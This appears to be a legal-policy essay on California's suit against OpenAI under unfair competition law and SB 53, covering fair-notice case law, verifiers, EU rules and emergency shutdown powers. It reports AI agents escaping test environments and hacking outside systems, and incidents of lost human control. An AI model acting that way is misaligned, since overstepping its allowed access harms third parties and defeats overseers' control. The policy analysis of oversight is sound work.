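Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its caption cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, and news reports of the suit describe no SB 53 claim. SB 53 may still be relevant, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs use a breach of another statute to prove one.

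The state's deception argument would fit quite naturally under SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception. The unfair competition law has no similar exception and does not require the state to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

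The older laws also offer stronger remedies. The court order Bonta wants could specify safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the company. The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If a court counted each person OpenAI misled as a violation, the total for a million people would be $5 billion.

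NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta's summary of what the law requires: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." This is no more precise than "material risk," since it doesn't specify which safeguards are proper. But the state has the advantage of suing over attacks that actually happened, so a judge can ask what would have prevented them.

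OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the Hugging Face attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. In a separate framework for disclosing such incidents, published in September, the company said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain," Reuters reported. This is a lower threshold for reporting than SB 53's, because OpenAI does not first have to decide whether an incident shows a material risk.

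NPR says that the state used OpenAI's own disclosures to prepare its complaint, so other companies may decide to publish less. But the state is also criticizing OpenAI over incidents it did not make public, which gives those companies a reason to publish more.

### One official's choices

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their systems also hacked into places they should not have. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

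The state may have good reasons for suing only OpenAI so far. It alleges a very large number of incidents, a severe attack on another company and poor cooperation with its investigation. A prosecutor does not have to sue everyone at once, and Bonta may yet act against others. But a company trying to learn from the case cannot tell which of these allegations mattered most. The laws the state has invoked do not specify, for example, whether 20 losses of control with full cooperation would have been acceptable.

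The Attorney General's discretion also matters when he does not act. Only his office can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not sue to enforce its reading of OpenAI's framework. Ten months after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a developer whose framework uses the same wording would still not know whether the state accepts OpenAI's interpretation, the critics' interpretation, or neither.

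## Guidance, outside verification and emergency orders

A regulator with power to interpret SB 53 could have announced within weeks which reading of OpenAI's framework it would enforce, without suing anyone. Under many broad laws, the legislature writes a general duty and an agency explains it. But an agency that wants to penalise companies has to explain the duty early and clearly enough. Three federal appeals courts have considered how much a regulator must say. All three sit outside California, so judges in California can follow their decisions but don't have to.

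### What a regulator has to make clear

*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) concerned a General Electric shop in Georgia that took apart old electrical transformers containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once used as insulating fluid. Federal regulations required the company to flush each transformer with solvent and then dispose of the contaminated liquid, normally by burning it. The company first distilled the used solvent so it could reuse some, then burned the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency said the regulations did not allow the extra step and fined the company $25,000.

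The D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading of its own regulations but cancelled the fine, because a company reading them could not have known that distilling was forbidden. The agency's own offices had disagreed about this. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and its other public statements. A direct warning before the violation would also have given fair notice.

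The regulator fared much better in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The commission had no regulations on how hotels should secure their computers, but it sued under a federal law against "unfair" business practices. Wyndham argued that it was owed the same ascertainable certainty as General Electric.

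The Third Circuit refused, reasoning that the stricter test applies when a court defers to an agency's interpretation, whereas here the judges would interpret the statute themselves. Wyndham was therefore entitled only to fair notice that a court could find its conduct unfair. Companies could tell from the statute roughly what to weigh: the probability and size of the harm to customers against the cost of better security. The judges admitted that some cases would be borderline, but wrote that due process does not entitle a company to enough precision to "eliminate all close calls." Wyndham's case did not look close, since the company had allegedly left out basic protections such as firewalls and had been hacked repeatedly. The commission had also published a security guide for businesses, along with its complaints against other companies.

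SB 53 resembles the law in *Wyndham* more than the regulations in *General Electric*, because the Attorney General has to ask a court to interpret it. That helps California a good deal, since the Third Circuit accepted a civil standard in *Wyndham* that depended on probability and had no numerical cut-off. But that law required companies to compare the risk with the cost of reducing it, and SB 53 doesn't specify what to compare a "material" risk with. The FTC could also point to a decade of data security cases, while California has no record of SB 53 cases.

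LabMD, a medical laboratory, exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people after its billing manager installed a file-sharing program. The FTC ordered it to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly but threw out the order because it did not tell the company to do or stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert on what was reasonable, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them.

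In the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge who followed *LabMD* would require any injunction to name specific safeguards, such as cutting off internet access during hacking tests. Bonta's summary of the law, that companies should not build or test dangerous things "without proper safeguards," might be clear enough to sue under, but it would be too vague for such an order.

### Ways to explain a broad law

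A binding regulation is the most authoritative form of explanation. A California agency normally has to publish its proposal, accept comments for at least 45 days and submit the result for legal review. It can adopt an emergency regulation within weeks, but the regulation expires after about six months unless the agency renews it. A regulation could, for example, define a cyberattack risk as material once a model completes a specified set of attacks without human help. Developers would then have nearly as much notice as they get from the computing threshold.

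Agencies can publish informal guidance much faster than regulations, but California limits how they can use it. State law prohibits an agency from enforcing a general guideline that it has not adopted as a regulation. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused for this reason to give weight to a labour agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers. So if an agency announced on its website that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 was material, it probably could not fine a developer for exceeding that figure. A developer that stayed below it could still cite the announcement in its defence.

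The state's existing guidance on SB 53 is thin. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that explains how developers can report incidents, repeats the Legislature's remark about "due care" proportional to foreseeable risks and refers readers to the text of the bill, so a developer that did not understand the bill would learn little from the page.

Technical standards could settle how to run a test. A standard for hacking evaluations might specify the practice network, the tools the model gets and the number of attempts, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get similar results. It would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question. Standards also tend to take years to write, often with help from the companies that will have to follow them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate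 national and international standards, but does not require them to meet any particular one.

An advance ruling would help the invented company most. The company could describe its model's untested hacking ability to an official and ask whether the risk was material. California's original consumer privacy law let businesses ask the Attorney General how to comply, until a 2020 ballot measure changed the system. With perhaps ten large developers, the state could afford to offer the same service for SB 53. But it would need staff who could judge the test results, and a company about to release a model would not want to wait months for an answer.

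A state can also warn a company and give it time to fix, or "cure," a violation before seeking a penalty. In Colorado, the governor's working group proposed a 90-day cure period about three weeks before xAI sued over the AI Act, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). After the suit, the state's Attorney General promised not to enforce the law until any new rules were complete. A cure period removes nearly all the unfairness of a vague duty to file documents, because a developer that misread the law can file late and pay nothing. It doesn't help when the mistake can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Some companies will also wait for a warning before they comply, because they can fix a first violation without penalty.

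SB 53 contains a small safe harbour, a provision that treats a company as compliant if it takes specified steps. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations designating federal incident-reporting requirements that are at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow them counts as complying with the state's reporting duty, but violates SB 53 if it breaks them. The provision gives good notice because a company can choose the clearer text, but it covers only incident reports and works only if a suitable federal requirement exists.

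| Tool | Notice it gives | How fast it can change | Who controls it | Does SB 53 provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding regulation | Strong, if it names tests or figures | Months, or weeks in an emergency | A state agency | Only to designate federal reporting requirements |
| Informal guidance | Moderate, and courts may disagree with it | Days | A state agency | A reporting page, with nothing on "material" |
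| Technical standard | Strong on methods, weak on acceptable risk | Usually years | Standards bodies and their members | Developers must describe how they use standards |
| Advance ruling | Very strong, but for one company | Weeks for each request | The official who answers | No |
| Time to cure | Strong, but only after a violation | At once, case by case | The enforcing official | No |
| Safe harbour | Strong for companies that take the listed steps | As fast as someone can revise the steps | Whoever writes the steps | Only for incident reports |

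The Governor of California (2025) listed the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations among the act's main features. The table leaves them out because they go to the Legislature and not to developers, who have nobody to ask when they have questions about their own models.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act uses wording at least as broad as California's, but the EU later added a detailed explanation. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk," which roughly means a risk with a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no casualty figure, and "significant" is no more exact than California's "material."

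The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can satisfy these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and advocacy groups. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to examine four kinds of risk in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must define levels of risk in advance, say which are acceptable and why, and test each model against them before release. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

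The code is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that do not sign must show this in some other adequate way. This is much like a safe harbour, though the European Commission can still question whether a signatory has done what it promised. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules have converged on the same few measures, beginning with a safety framework. They differ in how much the authorities explain. The code, for example, gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for several other serious harms. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to be reported within five days if the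 code covered the experimental models involved. Under SB 53, a developer first has to work out whether such an attack is reportable.

The code is not much clearer than SB 53 on the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Each company still sets its own limit, and the Commission then judges whether the company's reasons are good enough. A signatory knows which documents to write and which tests to run, but not what probability of a catastrophe the Commission would tolerate.

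Developers' duties under the act began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the most it could owe for one violation of SB 53. A company facing a fine that large for tolerating too much risk would have strong reason to argue that the act does not define how much is too much, and it could base that argument on the EU's principle of legal certainty.

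### California's verifiers and auditors

California is trying to build up outside expertise on AI before deciding exactly how to use it. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for recognising independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

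CalMatters pointed out that neither law requires a company to hire anyone. The laws also won't operate fully for some time. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organizations must meet. A second deadline, apparently for the auditor registry, is December 1, 2027.

The division of labour makes sense, but an auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 has no better definition of "material" than the developer does. A verification organization is better placed because it can say how dangerous it thinks a model is without putting its opinion in the statute's terms.

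### Whether a verifier's approval should protect a developer

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. The idea is attractive for fair notice because a developer could get an expert's answer before release and rely on it, instead of having to predict how a judge would read "material" or "reasonable."

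Due process already protects some reliance of this kind. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have a chance to show that the responsible agency's regulations had misled it into thinking it didn't need one. The case does not apply directly to private verifiers, because they are not government agencies. But if California licensed verifiers, told developers to use them and then fined a developer for something its verifier had approved, the developer could make a similar argument even without a safe harbour.

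Developers usually choose and pay the people who evaluate them. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan called this a possible conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work, CalMatters reported. The pressure would be much greater if an evaluator's approval gave a developer legal protection worth billions of dollars.

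Suppose ten of the next 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release. A strict verifier catches nine of them, a more lenient one catches five, and each approves the rest. If approval bars lawsuits over harm, developers will prefer the lenient verifier, and people injured by the five dangerous models it approves will have no claim. Market competition would then reward the less careful verifier unless the state could tell the two apart, which is difficult when disasters are rare.

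The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposal for federal oversight, argues that liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" would give developers' other duties consequences. It also questions whether private assessors are needed at all, suggesting that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government team could be faster and more independent.

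A narrower protection would keep most of the benefit. Approval could shield a developer from civil penalties on the questions the verifier examined, as long as the developer had disclosed everything relevant and had not substantially changed the model since. Victims could still sue for negligence, and a jury could treat the approval as evidence of care without having to accept it as proof. The invented company could then release its model without fearing a fine over the word "material," but would still have good reason to look for dangers its verifier had missed.

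The state could also reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the verifier itself. The state's November expert report suggested considering this, according to CalMatters. The report also recommended licensing verifiers and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence. The more control the state takes over verifiers, the fairer it becomes to let developers rely on them.

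### The November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency produced the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom had asked them in September whether the law should place verifiers inside the large developers' laboratories, and whether verifiers should check developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He also asked about a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents.

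The report's most important proposal for fair notice is that the state, rather than each company, should set baseline standards. Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Developers would no longer write the standards the state enforces against them, and would have a specific test to pass.

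How well outside verification works depends on who makes the final decision about compliance. If the state required "adequate protection against theft of model weights", five verifiers might write five different tests. A developer would know what its own verifier required, but the Attorney General could later call that test too easy. The developer would then face the same problem as General Electric, which got different answers from different offices. The state could avoid this by approving the tests in advance and promising not to penalise anyone who passed them honestly. The Legislature would also be wise to put the main criteria in the statute itself, since the Ninth Circuit faulted the design code for giving companies too little guidance.

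Wider incident reporting would be a clear improvement if the new definition named events that engineers can recognise, as the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August does. One such event is an agent getting into an outside computer without permission. Clear wording would matter even more under the proposed 48-hour deadline. The deadline for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

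The report also proposes letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes this as a cap on the computing power a company can use for AI research done by AI. Such a cap would be less precise than SB 53's computing threshold, because a company would have to decide which computing to count. An agent that designs and runs experiments all night would plainly count, but it is less clear whether an assistant that corrects a human researcher's code would. The report recommends making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate their work. If that duty came first, the state could see how companies count before it chose a limit.

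Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks such limits need to be in place within nine months, because AI might be doing nearly all AI research by the summer of 2027. California's criteria for verifiers are not due until May. If he is right about the timing, the state may have to act before detailed standards exist, and emergency powers would matter more than outside verification.

### Shutdown orders

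The proposed emergency power would let state officials order a developer to halt a model. UA.News reports that the trigger would be compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

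Other accounts describe a narrower power. CalMatters reported that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that goes wrong, and Al Bayan reported that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. Under the narrower version, a developer already dealing with the problem could keep control by responding quickly. A bill would need to settle which version applies.

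An order largely avoids the problem of fair notice because its recipient does not have to guess what the law requires. If an official tells a company to disconnect a named model's agents from the internet by 6 p.m., the company can comply without knowing what "catastrophic" means, and it can expect a penalty if it refuses. *LabMD* shows how the state could lose this advantage by wording an order vaguely. An order to "take reasonable steps to contain the model" would leave the company guessing during an emergency. The protocols that Al Bayan describes would help, since developers would prepare specific measures in advance, such as stopping a training run, disabling agents or restricting access, and the state could then order one of them by name.

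Another concern is that the trigger is vague enough for officials to shut down a company they disliked. "Compelling evidence" requires strong proof but does not specify how large the danger must be. An official might have excellent evidence that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that week, and it is unclear from the trigger as reported whether that would be enough. A definition can add little. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk."

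In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal law that let inspectors close a strip mine immediately, before any hearing, if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The law defined a danger as imminent if people could reasonably expect it to cause substantial physical harm outside the mine before the operator could correct it. Mining companies objected that the law gave inspectors too much discretion, but the Court found the definition specific enough to control them. It also noted that a company could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

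California could borrow that definition. A threat from a model would be imminent if the harm was likely to occur before the developer could contain it or a judge could hear the case. If a judge could hold a hearing in three days, officials would need to go to court before acting on a danger three weeks away. This definition still does not specify how probable the harm must be, but it limits the emergency power to cases where waiting is the main danger, and it gives a reviewing judge a factual question to decide.

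Quick review also limits the cost of a mistaken order. Suppose a two-day shutdown costs a developer and its customers $40 million and would prevent an attack that would do $10 billion in damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 250. At the same daily cost, a 60-day shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 1 in 8. A low threshold for a brief order and a much higher one for extending it would therefore be easier to defend than a single threshold for both.

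Fair notice becomes a problem again if the state punishes a developer for not shutting down its model before officials intervened. Al Bayan reports that the developer would have the first responsibility to contain a fault as soon as it discovers one. If the Legislature attached a penalty to that duty, the developer would have to judge whether a risk was serious enough to require a shutdown, with no official order and perhaps only hours to decide. The invented company would face much the same uncertainty as it does over "material risk," but a wrong guess would mean either a fine or the loss of its main product. The state could reduce the unfairness by penalising only a failure to follow the company's own verified shutdown plan.

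According to Al Bayan, the report concedes that it is hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers. A developer that has published its weights can obey an emergency order to switch off its own service while thousands of copies keep running elsewhere. The state could send separate orders to the hosting companies it can identify, but somebody running a copy on a private machine may never hear of the order. A court could hardly let the state fine that person for disobeying it.
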